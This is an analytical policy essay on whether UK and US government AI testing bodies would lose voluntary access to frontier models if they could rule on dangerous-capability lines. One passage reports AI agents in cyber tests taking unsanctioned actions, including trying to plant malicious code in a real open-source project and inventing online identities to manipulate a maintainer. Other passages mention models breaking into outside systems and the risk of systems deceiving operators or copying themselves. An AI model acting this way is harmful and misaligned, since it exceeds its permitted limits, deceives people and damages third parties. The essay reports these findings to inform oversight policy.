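# Would Judging Capability Lines Cost Government AI Testers Their Voluntary Access to Models?

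## The government testers and the access they have

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, often before public release. The models come from frontier developers, the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These developers give the two bodies access by voluntary agreement. Neither body can compel a developer to provide access or stop it from releasing a model.

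Some proposals would have a government tester rule on whether a model is too dangerous to release as it stands. A common objection is that developers give testers access only because the findings aren't binding, so a tester with the power to rule would soon lose that access. Whether this is right depends partly on what the testers do with a model and how much access they now have.

### What the two institutes are

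The British government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute's page on the government website says it is part of the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) limited its role from the start, stating that it is "not a regulator", will not designate any AI system as safe, and is not responsible for release decisions. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) reports that the institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025.

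CAISI is a unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement and standards agency inside the US Department of Commerce. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, it had no permanent legal standing as of May 2026; some members of Congress had drafted bills to put it into statute, but none had passed. Its remit therefore depends heavily on the commerce secretary's directions, which matters to any proposal to give it more power.

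The British testers have a wider remit than CAISI. In 2023 the government listed four areas: abilities that could help someone commit a crime or build a weapon, effects on society, the strength of a system's own safeguards, and loss of control, such as a system deceiving its human operators or copying itself without permission. CAISI concentrates on national security, which in practice means cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, all of which the British remit also covers. CAISI also examines AI systems from rival countries for hidden back doors.

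### How a test runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) described its procedure in 2024 in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. The scheme was then a pilot, and the institute called it an ideal end state, so its timings show roughly how long this kind of work takes but may not match current practice.

Before a model arrives, staff pick a path to harm, such as an attack on a company's computer network, work out what an attacker would need from an AI model, and build tasks to test for it. They also need baselines, because a score of 60% on a set of hacking tasks means very little without something to compare it to. To get them, staff run the tasks on publicly available models or have people attempt them, using experts or novices depending on the attacker they have in mind.

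The developer then gives the tester access, and the kind of access matters a lot. Hurel and colleagues distinguish three levels in a paper that Google supported and that deals with private evaluators rather than government ones. With black-box access, the tester sends queries and reads the answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings. White-box access opens up everything: the weights (the numbers learned in training that make up the model), the architecture, the training data and the development documents.

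A finished product's safeguards will normally make it refuse to help with a network attack, and the tester learns almost nothing from a refusal about whether the model could have helped. The tester can spend days breaking the safeguards, or the developer can supply a version without them.

Testers next try to draw out the best performance a model can give, a process called elicitation. They refine their prompts, connect the model to tools such as web search, and sometimes train it further on relevant examples. They keep practice tasks separate from scored tasks, because otherwise the score would overstate the model's ability. Underestimates are harder to rule out. UK AISI admitted in 2024 that it had a long way to go before it could claim to draw out as much as a motivated attacker might.

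The scoring itself goes in tiers:

- Tier 1 is automated. Question sets and agent tasks run in a few days, and one to two weeks cover the whole process, including quality checks and reporting. For network attack, UK AISI makes heavy use of "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must find an item hidden in a target computer system.
- Tier 2 follows if tier 1 turns up a relevant jump in ability. Staff spend another one to two weeks on manual work: tailoring the elicitation to this model, devising new attack strategies, and looking closely at individual successes and failures.
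- Tier 3 is for large jumps or alarming results. Specialists probe the model at length, and the institute may run a study that compares people who have the model's help with people who have only existing tools such as internet search. This takes several weeks.

After testing, the testers report to the developer. They may describe particular attacks that got past the safeguards, which the developer can try to block before launch. They also inform their own government, and the founding paper allows them to share findings with regulators, other countries and the public when it is safe to do so. UK AISI's account of 2024 describes no further step at which the developer must respond to the report or wait for it.

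Testing a model that sets off every alarm takes more than a month across all the tiers. If a developer lends a model for only one week, testers have time for tier 1 and little else.

### What follows from a finding

Suppose UK AISI gets access to a model four weeks before its launch. Its testers find that the model can break into and take control of a simulated company network without human help. What happens next depends on the institute's role.

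Both institutes now only advise. They report what they find, and others decide what to do about it. In the example, the tester's work ends once the developer has a report and ministers have a warning. The developer may then delay the launch, add safeguards, limit the model to certain customers, or release on the planned day and accept the risk. Ministers can use the warning to prepare.

To adjudicate, a tester needs a capability line, a stated level of dangerous ability at which a model is treated differently. One such line might be the ability to take over a defended network of a given size without human help. The tester rules on whether the model has crossed the line, and the ruling has a set consequence. For instance, the developer might have to delay the launch until it has added safeguards and the tester has tried and failed to break them.

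The two roles differ less on the technical side than they appear to. In 2024 the UK's AI Security Institute was already trying to identify what it called capability thresholds, which are testable abilities that point to severe risk and should trigger action. It wanted to settle in advance which results would count as above a threshold. That work would provide most of the measurement an adjudicator needs, but an adjudicator's findings would also have consequences. A successful attack in the laboratory is good evidence that a model is over the line, but a failed attack is much weaker evidence that it is under, because the testers may not have drawn out the model's full ability. An adviser can just report that uncertainty, while an adjudicator has to rule either way. In 2024 the institute thought the science was too young for testers to certify systems as safe.

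A tester's role doesn't depend on whether its access to models is voluntary or mandated. Access is voluntary if the developer grants it by agreement and may lawfully refuse, and mandated if the law requires it and penalizes refusal. A law could require developers to hand over every new model and still leave the tester an adviser. The American AI Security Act, a bill that two members of the US House of Representatives introduced in November 2026, would change both access and role. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the National Security Agency their models before release, and deployment would generally depend on carrying out the agency's recommendations.

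In the version of the example where access is voluntary and the tester adjudicates, UK AISI rules that the model is over the line, and the launch slips by two months. The developer has another model due in the autumn. It could lawfully refuse to give UK AISI access to that model, though the refusal would probably make the news. It could also offer worse terms, allowing five days of testing instead of four weeks, leaving the safeguards on and providing no engineer to answer questions. UK AISI could still truthfully announce that it had tested the model, but by its own 2024 timings it would barely have got through tier 1.

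A developer could reduce a tester's depth of access without refusing access altogether. Depth of access covers the time a tester gets before release, versions of the model with safeguards removed, internal information, and help from the developer's staff. Any claim that testers would "lose access" has to allow for such a reduction, which is much harder to observe from outside than a refusal.

### The terms in 2026

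The American agreements began in August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum with the US institute. The memoranda provided for access to major new models before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the total to five developers. By then it had renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities. Tom's Hardware counted the five as every major US frontier lab, though Meta is not among them.

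NIST's announcement that day, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, is the fullest public statement of what CAISI receives. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased. That figure includes tests done after release, so it does not show how often CAISI tested a model before release. Developers "frequently" supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed. The agreements support testing in classified settings, and experts from across the government can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce.

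This is fairly deep access for a voluntary arrangement. A model without safeguards is about the most sensitive thing a developer could share with testers, short of the model's weights.

NIST did not say in the announcement how long before a launch CAISI gets a model, what a developer may hold back, whether CAISI needs permission to publish, or how either side can end the arrangement. These are the most important terms to see, because a developer that wanted to punish CAISI for an unwelcome finding would probably use them first.

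Less is known about a second set of American terms. On 3 August 2026 the White House announced that it had finalised a voluntary testing framework, which President Trump had ordered in June, but it did not disclose the document, the measures testers would use or a starting date, as Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. The text was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) notes that the level of cyber ability that brings a model under the framework is also classified.

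The terms of British access are no clearer. In *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, the UK AI Security Institute describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "voluntary collaborations" intended to help governments understand the risks and help developers secure their systems. Google DeepMind also gave the institute early access to its Gemini 3 model. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on models under test, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). His answer would not have revealed whether one of those companies had stopped giving access that month.

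### CAISI in late 2026

By the autumn of 2026 the American institute was in poor shape. Its name had changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its budget was $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (8 November 2026). That would put UK AISI's budget at roughly $80 million.

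It also had no permanent director. Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, gave up his Anthropic equity to take the post but held it for only four days in April. White House officials had reportedly worried about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has also served as acting director since then.

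CAISI had also stopped publishing its evaluations, and by August members of Congress were asking why. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was still publishing research in late October, as its *Updates on AISI's work* shows.

The change in CAISI's chain of command has the most bearing on any future power to issue rulings. Two former officials told the Associated Press, on condition of anonymity, that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The month before, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a similar account from the news site The Information. It said the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official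 attributed the planned move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

Critics fear that political staff could soften or bury findings to please the industry. Others expect that being closer to the president will bring the institute more attention and perhaps more money. Both could be right. But a developer deciding whether to give a body access to a model when that body could delay the model's launch would have to ask who was really making the ruling, and by November that was unclear in the American case.

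CAISI's troubles show that a tester can lose staff, independence or its public voice while all its access agreements stay in force. The dispute over capability lines is about whether UK AISI and CAISI, which now have access as advisers, would lose their agreements or get shallower access under them if they judged whether models had crossed the lines.

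## The view that testers keep their access by having no power

One view is that developers let UK AISI and CAISI test unreleased models because nothing the institutes find can delay them. If so, giving either institute the job of judging whether models cross capability lines would be a bad trade, because developers would then give it fewer models to test.

### The argument in five steps

1. Access is optional. A developer may lawfully refuse to lend a model, or lend it on poor terms.
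2. Developers agree because they expect sharing to cost them little. An adviser takes up some engineers' time and may find something embarrassing, but it can't delay a launch.
3. A power to judge raises the expected cost, because any test might now end in a delay or an order to add safeguards.
4. Access therefore shrinks. Some developers refuse, and others give shallower access.
5. The knowledge the government loses is worth more than the power it gains.

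The first step is documented in both countries. The third follows almost directly from arithmetic. Suppose a developer sees a 10% chance that a tester will rule against its next model, and expects such a ruling to delay the launch by 60 days. Lending the model to that tester then costs the developer an average of six days of sales, while lending it to a tester that only advises costs none.

Holders of the view mostly assume the second and fourth steps. The second is a claim about developers' motives, for which they offer little direct evidence. The fourth follows from the third only if the developer's expected loss is greater than what it gains from a test. An expected loss of six days of sales will put off a developer if the test is worth three days of sales to it, but not if the test is worth twenty. The argument therefore depends on how close developers already are to refusing, which its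 holders don't estimate.

The fifth step compares knowledge with power, and defenders of the present system have a good case on knowledge. eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) describes cyber tests that needed unusually deep access. Over four days in July 2026, UK AISI ran AI agents 122 times with internet access and with the developers' cyber classifiers, which screen for hacking, turned off. The agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs. In the worst case, an agent built on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried and failed to slip malicious code into a real open-source project, and invented online identities to win over one of its maintainers. A tester with an ordinary customer's account, and the classifiers still running, might never have seen this behaviour.

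### Who holds it, and in what form

The best-known statement of UK AISI's position is the line in its founding paper that it is "not a regulator". In the same paper, the UK government said that the institute would not determine government regulation and would exchange information with companies voluntarily. It also suggested that the institute could act as a "trusted intermediary", since competition law and intellectual property concerns limit what developers can tell one another. The paper doesn't argue that having no regulatory power would help the institute get access, although a company might plausibly confide in such a body and not in an enforcement agency. Under the paper's division of labour, the institute finds out what models can do and others use the findings to make rules. The findings could therefore have consequences, provided that another body imposes them.

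Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) come closer to this argument in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*. They studied the British, American and Japanese institutes, none of which had regulatory powers. They judged that an institute is better placed to work with companies, and avoids bureaucracy and political fights, if it leaves regulation to other agencies. This is their opinion, and they did not measure whether testers with less power get more access.

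In the same paper, however, Araujo and colleagues write that the institutes' place inside government has probably helped them negotiate access, because companies that don't cooperate face the prospect of stronger enforcement. If that is right, developers cooperate partly because others in government might use their power. A government that convincingly promised never to act on any finding could then get less access.

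Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, has given the fullest defence of the present system. In one of his shorter, earlier versions, he was asked in October 2025 about making tests compulsory and replied that the institute works in "voluntary collaboration" with developers, according to Parallel Parliament. The Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026) records an exchange on 8 July 2026 in which an MP, Charlie Maynard, pressed him at length.

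Narayan said that, to his knowledge, no country, "certainly outside the United States", gets models before release because a statute requires it. He added that Britain is the only country apart from the United States that gets such early access from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. He put this down to "state capacity", meaning the skill the government has built up in the institute, and said that it worked even though none of these companies is incorporated or trains its models in Britain. He called the access "very tenuous" and asked why Britain should switch from a mechanism that had delivered it.

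He also gave a reason to think that the power on offer is worth little. When Maynard said that Britain can't stop these models from being released, Narayan agreed and added that it can't stop very capable Chinese models either, many of which anyone can download and run. If a comparable model will arrive from China anyway, blocking a Western one protects the public only until it does. Narayan concluded that the country has to strengthen its defences against attack as well as assess models. This is the best support that any holder of the fifth step gives for it, but its strength depends on how long the comparable model takes to arrive, and he gave no figure for that.

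The rest of his case supports the view less than it seems to. Experience in a country that has never passed such a statute can't show what would happen under one. He says the institute has access because it is good at its work, which is a separate matter from its lack of power. It would still be good at its work if it gained the power to judge capability lines, and developers would have to weigh that skill against the new risk. He was also answering a question about mandated access, and reasons not to compel access aren't necessarily reasons not to judge capability lines.

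Narayan does not treat the voluntary system as a matter of principle either. He told the committee that he was "not at all ruling out" putting it into statute. On 3 August, after Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during tests, he defended the arrangement to Paul Sandle of Reuters on the grounds that the institute had early access to almost every frontier model from Western companies. But he said that if regulation came to look like a better way of protecting the public, "of course, we will look at it".

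So far the British government has increased UK AISI's capacity without changing its powers. Narayan promised in October to "legislate wherever necessary", according to Eastern Eye's *Kanishka Narayan calls for stronger UK cyber defences against AI threats*, but he was talking about making Britain harder to attack. Later that month the government announced a further £120 million for the institute, as AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published around the start of December, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asks rather than requires developers to be transparent, and offers them the institute's independent evaluations.

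### The executive order of 2 June 2026

The White House wrote a version of this view into Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order opens with a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Its third section sets up a channel through which developers can show the government their models before release.

The order took about a month to settle. In early May, the New York Times reported that the administration was considering a working group of officials and industry executives to work out how to vet new models. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reported that under one option, intelligence and cyber officials would oversee the review, though it would not necessarily block a release. Tom's Hardware described the reported plan as a mandatory review and said Anthropic's Mythos model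 had prompted it.

In late May President Trump called off a signing ceremony for an AI order, saying that he "didn't like certain aspects of it". The White House had already invited technology executives. He signed the final text in private nearly two weeks later. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) reports that the earlier version would have asked for up to 90 days of access before a model's wider release. The final order asks for up to 30. The newspaper adds that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, and Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council, reportedly had influential roles in the order.

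*Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) calls the two texts "nearly identical". That may be true of their design, but the cut from 90 days to 30 matters to testers. Based on UK AISI's 2024 timings, 90 days would cover all three tiers of testing. Thirty days would cover the automated tests and the manual follow-up, but may leave only a few days for specialist work that takes several weeks.

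However, the two periods may not be directly comparable. The law firm Latham & Watkins points out in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) that the 30 days end when the developer releases the model to "trusted partners", a selected group that gets it early, rather than to the public. If those partners get the model a month before the public, the government could see it two months before the public does.

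The cut is some evidence for the view. Neither version is known to have given the government power to block a release, yet the time was reduced to a third, so somebody near the president seems to have wanted to limit the time itself. But the cut happened in the White House, before any developer had to choose whether to take part, so it doesn't show that developers would have refused 90 days.

The third section of the order has three parts:

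- Section 3(a) tells officials to develop a classified benchmarking process that measures models' advanced cyber abilities, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, makes the determination after consulting other officials.
- Section 3(b) tells them to design a voluntary framework. Under it a developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with the government to choose the trusted partners. The access comes with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property.
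- Section 3(c) says that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

Officials had 60 days to do this, and finalised the framework in early August. The order doesn't mention CAISI. CAISI's parent agency, NIST, has a consulting role, while the Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency take the lead.

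Section 3(c) only prevents officials from citing this section as their authority for mandatory licensing, although the Washington Examiner describes the order as having prohibited such licensing. Congress could still create a licence, and another part of the order preserves the powers agencies already hold under other laws. The disclaimer assures developers that bringing a model in under this framework won't by itself give the government control over the model's release.

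The same section nonetheless has the government judging a capability line, because the threshold for a covered model is based on cyberattack capability. The NSA's director sets the threshold. It is secret, and crossing it triggers nothing compulsory, but deciding which models cross it takes the same kind of judgment an adjudicator would make. Ropes & Gray, another law firm, calls this the NSA's "gatekeeper role".

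This weakens the simplest form of the view. If judging a model were enough to drive developers away, it would make little sense for a framework to invite them to bring models in for judgment. The defensible version is that developers can accept the judgment but object to the consequence. A tester could then say openly that a model had crossed a line and keep its access, as long as the finding didn't require anyone to act.

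Even that version has to account for consequences that no law imposes. Ropes & Gray warns that voluntary frameworks tend to harden into expected practice once most of an industry has joined, and that a company that stays out may face informal pressure. A developer that thinks a few years ahead will count this as a drawback of taking part, whatever section 3(c) says. The firm also lists drawbacks unrelated to a power to block. Developers can't see the benchmark in advance, and foreign companies may hesitate to hand a model to an American intelligence agency. These drawbacks could shrink access even if the tester never gained any power.

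### Reassurance without protection

One objection is that a tester with no power to act on its findings reassures the public without making it safer. Hatheway argued, while the executive order was still being prepared, that "merely reviewing a model without consequence does not equate with meaningful oversight".

A tester can give this kind of reassurance without meaning to. UK AISI said in its founding paper that it would not call any system safe. But its evaluations appear in the safety documents that developers publish with their models, as Narayan himself told the committee. A reader who sees a government tester's name there may well assume that somebody in government approved the release.

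The Labour MP Anneliese Dodds made the point in May 2026, when she said that UK AISI's analysis before release had not prevented Grok, xAI's chatbot, from producing more than 3 million sexualised images, according to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2026). In July, however, when Narayan listed the companies that give the institute early access, he named Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, but not xAI. If UK AISI never had Grok before its release, the case shows that voluntary access has gaps, not that the institute tested the model and could do nothing.

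Maynard's examples are harder to reconcile with this view. He told the Business and Trade Committee that UK AISI had been unable to verify how well the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 worked. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, he said, it had only interim results from a compressed testing window. Narayan disputed the suggestion that the institute had failed to evaluate the models, and offered to send the committee details of a "pretty full set" of tests. But if Maynard is right about the testing window, the institute was short of time even though it had no power to delay anything. On this view, the government is supposed to get deep access in exchange for having no power, and in this case it may have got less.

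Those who hold this view reply that findings do protect people, because others act on them voluntarily. Narayan said the institute helps companies strengthen their safeguards and passes what it learns to the security agencies and the National Cyber Security Centre, which use it to protect critical infrastructure. Sharing findings with these agencies requires only the model from the developer, so it works even when the developer ignores the report.

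Some evidence supports this. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit UK AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before deployment, but say that its operating model, which relies on developers' goodwill, has been under threat. The clearest named case is Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications* (2026), a minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations with access to both before release, and that it had used them to identify risks in advance.

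That is good evidence of early warning but weaker evidence that the flaws get fixed. The count doesn't show how many were fixed, and the minister's statement doesn't establish that Anthropic changed either model in response. Developers probably fix many of the flaws that testers report, because a flaw in a model's safeguards is bad for its developer too, and fixing one may take an engineer a few days.

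The reply is much weaker when the remedy is expensive. Suppose the testers find that a model can take over a company's network, that no available safeguard reliably prevents it, and that the only safe course is to hold the model back for six months while a rival launches. The security agencies can use the warning to prepare, but they can't patch every network in the country before the launch date, and the developer decides whether to wait.

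## The view that testing should be compulsory and its findings binding

Supporters of binding tests want a law that requires every frontier developer to hand over its models for testing, and a public body that can block the release of any model that fails. They can accept the prediction that developers will start refusing tests once a test can stop a launch, and they see it as a reason to end the right to refuse.

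### Where voluntary access breaks down

Voluntary access is most likely to fail when a finding is expensive to act on. A developer that has cooperated for years over small flaws may not do so if a finding calls for a long delay. oliritchie's post to the new prime minister, *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, points out that UK AISI would have no powers to respond if it identified a serious risk.

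The developers that refuse may also be the ones whose models most need testing. In the earlier example, a developer saw a 10% chance of a 60-day delay, an average loss of six days of sales. Suppose its rival has built a far more dangerous model and puts the chance at 50%, for an average loss of 30 days. If a test is worth 20 days of sales to each of them, the first developer lends its model and the rival refuses, so the tester examines only the safer model.

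This effect should be weaker today because the testers only advise, but a developer might still avoid a test it expects to be embarrassing. xAI isn't on Narayan's list of companies that give UK AISI early access, which fits the argument, but it has an agreement with CAISI, so it hasn't avoided government testers altogether.

Testers can also lose access for reasons unrelated to their findings. Press reports in September 2026 said the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete, according to The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. UK AISI wrote in a letter that month that Anthropic had made clear no organisation outside the US had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. In October Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's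 Gemini 4 Argon, though he didn't name them all. He said a country relying on someone else's technology has "to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

UK AISI had no say over releases, yet it apparently went without at least one model, which is some evidence against the view that having no power protects a tester's access. The case doesn't clearly support compulsion either, because even if a British statute obliged Anthropic to hand over a model, the White House could still refuse to allow it.

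### Who would test and who would rule

The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent British research group that studies data and AI, published a proposal for a dedicated UK regulator on 13 July 2026. According to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), the regulator would have three powers:

- to compel developers to give access to their models for testing
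- to set conditions for a model's public release
- to intervene when it becomes clear that a model is causing harm.

If a model could break into a company's network and take it over, as in the earlier example, the regulator could use the first power to see the model before launch, the second to forbid release until the safeguards had withstood an expert attack, and the third to step in if criminals got round the safeguards anyway. The third power matters because tests can miss dangers, and a regulator that could act only at launch could not correct its mistakes afterwards.

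The Ada Lovelace Institute credits UK AISI with world-class technical capacity, but objects that its testers still depend on companies' voluntary cooperation and have no connection to regulatory action, which leaves a gap between identifying a risk and preventing it. An earlier blog post from the group, *Safety first?*, published the week before the Seoul AI summit of May 2024, argued that UK AISI's approach was so far failing to provide proper assurance that AI systems were safe. It called for new statutory powers to replace voluntary access, and for UK AISI to work with sector regulators on how people use these systems.

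Under the 2026 proposal, the new regulator would make the rulings. It could run its own tests or rely on UK AISI's, and the power to compel access would support either arrangement. The campaign group ControlAI would combine testing and ruling in one body by turning UK AISI into an independent regulator with authority to enforce safety standards. *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that speakers at an event in Parliament on 7 September 2026 called for licensing of advanced AI and a "statutory footing" for the institute. A statutory footing could mean very little, since a law could make the institute permanent without giving it any power over developers.

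Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, drawn from both Houses, has moved in the same direction. It had been examining what regulation might protect human rights when companies develop and use AI, a scope set out in UK Parliament's *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*. In September 2026 it called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. That regulator would presumably make the rulings, but the proposal doesn't settle who would test models before release. A body with so wide a remit might well leave the testing to UK AISI.

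The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026) identifies ten gaps in British policy, including "Lack of statutory powers for model access" and "Power to stop". If Parliament closed only the access gap, developers would have to let UK AISI test their models, but its findings would still be advisory.

US Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released a six-point AI safety framework on 7 October 2026. NIST would write safety standards for frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). The government and outside groups would test the models continuously, and independent auditors would confirm that developers were complying. A committee aide suggested that national security specialists might be needed to test whether a model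 can help design a biological or nuclear weapon, while outside groups might be better placed to test whether AI agents deceive their operators or escape from test environments.

NIST would set the standards, and several bodies would test models against them. Cantwell hasn't settled whether anyone would rule on a model's release, or who. Models with dangerous capabilities would get "heightened review and oversight". Enforcement could include civil or criminal penalties, depending on the violation, but the aide said it would have to be worked out in negotiations over a bill. A developer might face prosecution for breaching a standard even if no tester could have stopped the launch.

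The framework is still a clear shift for Cantwell, who co-sponsored a bill on voluntary testing standards earlier in the year. It may also matter more now than it did in October, because Democrats have since won majorities in Congress (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026), so she could soon chair the committee.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have asked for

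Two of the developers that give the testers access to their models have asked for compulsory testing, but they disagree about whether the government should be able to stop a release.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, supports compulsory testing with binding findings. His June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares frontier models to aircraft and proposes a system based on the Federal Aviation Administration, the US air safety regulator. A qualified third party, either a government agency or a private body that the government authorises and inspects, would have to test every model above a threshold of computing power. Based on the assessment, the government could "block or deter" deployment of a model that posed unacceptable risks. The power would cover only four risks: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the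 other three. Amodei also asks for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) notes that he was calling for this before the government clashed with Anthropic over Fable and Mythos that June.

The detailed framework that accompanied the essay is more tentative. Anthropic (2026) says there is "much room for debate" on how to block or deter unsafe models, and gives legislators a set of options. In one, an agency reviews the documents that developers and independent evaluators produce, and may act if it finds any of four violations:

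1. The developer hasn't completed and published the required safety documents or independent evaluation.
2. The evaluator wasn't sufficiently disinterested or qualified.
3. The evaluator didn't have enough time or access for a proper evaluation.
4. The developer's risk assessment or the evaluator's report found that the models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophe even with their safeguards.

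Under the third violation, a developer could be penalized just for giving testers shallow access. Neither UK AISI nor CAISI is known to have a voluntary agreement with a similar provision.

The fourth comes closest to a ruling on a capability line, but Anthropic suggests limits on how the agency could use it. One option, which Anthropic calls "cabined discretion", would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk, and another would require it to sue for any remedy. With both in place, an evaluator or the developer itself would find the danger, the agency would bring the case, and a judge would rule. The remedies Anthropic lists also apply mostly after a release: fines, a ban on deploying further models until the developer corrects the violation, and, in extreme cases, restrictions on models already in use. Amodei's essay describes something closer to a check that models must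 pass before launch.

OpenAI wants compulsory testing with non-binding findings. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal law published on 2 June, would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI would recommend safeguards but would have no power to "approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish the findings and its response to them. The blueprint would also bar federal agencies from using frontier systems that had not undergone a recognised evaluation, but a bad result would not trigger this ban.

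Khan (2026), in a commentary also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, concludes that "mandatory" here "quietly becomes closer to 'advisory'". The developer could still face bad publicity beforehand and lawsuits afterwards. Khan thinks this combination is workable for most risks but weakest for catastrophes, because liability doesn't undo them.

The blueprint would also let a developer release a model without penalty if CAISI missed a legal deadline for finishing its evaluation, even for lack of staff or hardware. Khan objects that this would weaken the testing requirement most when CAISI was most overloaded, and suggests a time-limited extension instead. The objection is stronger now than it was in June, because Khan had in mind a draft House bill that implied funding of about $100 million a year, and CAISI's actual budget is a tenth of that. OpenAI wants compulsory evaluations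 to start only once CAISI has enough expertise and capacity, which could take a long time on its present budget.

OpenAI renewed its call on 9 September, when Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, asked for "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation" in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). He referred back to the June blueprint for the main elements, including common testing, independent assessment and incident reporting. He also said that governments should establish "shared safety bars" for when development should slow or stop, which sounds like a capability line with a consequence. But he didn't say who would rule on whether a developer had met them, and he didn't ask for a government power to block a release. OpenAI might still tolerate such a power if someone else drafted it, since he said the company would support serious bills even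 if it would have designed them differently.

Some coverage made the September request sound stronger than it was. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* lists "mandatory alignment-evaluation gates before deployment" among the rules OpenAI wants. In Lehane's post, the gate is an internal measure that OpenAI introduced for its Astra model before wider use inside the company.

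### Binding everyone and binding volunteers

Government testers that ruled on models could still lose access to them, even though developers are asking for compulsory rules. The developers asked for rules that would bind their rivals too, whereas rulings made under today's voluntary agreements would bind only the developers that chose to lend their models.

The difference can reverse a developer's decision. Under a law that covers everyone, the developer with the 10% risk still expects to lose six days of sales. But if it values the law at ten days of sales, because an accident at a careless rival would damage the whole industry, it will support the law.

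Suppose instead that there is no such law, and the tester can rule only on models that developers lend it. The careless rival lends none, so its models remain untested and the developer that campaigned for the law loses most of the benefit. A delay would also let the rival take customers, which might double the developer's expected loss to twelve days of sales. Unless the test is worth more than that to the developer for some other reason, it will withhold its model, even though its views haven't changed.

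The numbers are invented, but both companies do want rules that cover their competitors. When OpenAI asked California in August to add rules to its AI safety law, it said it wanted to "raise the safety and security bar across the industry" (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic wants the agency to hold all covered models of equivalent capability to the same standards. Its framework would cover any developer that trains models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

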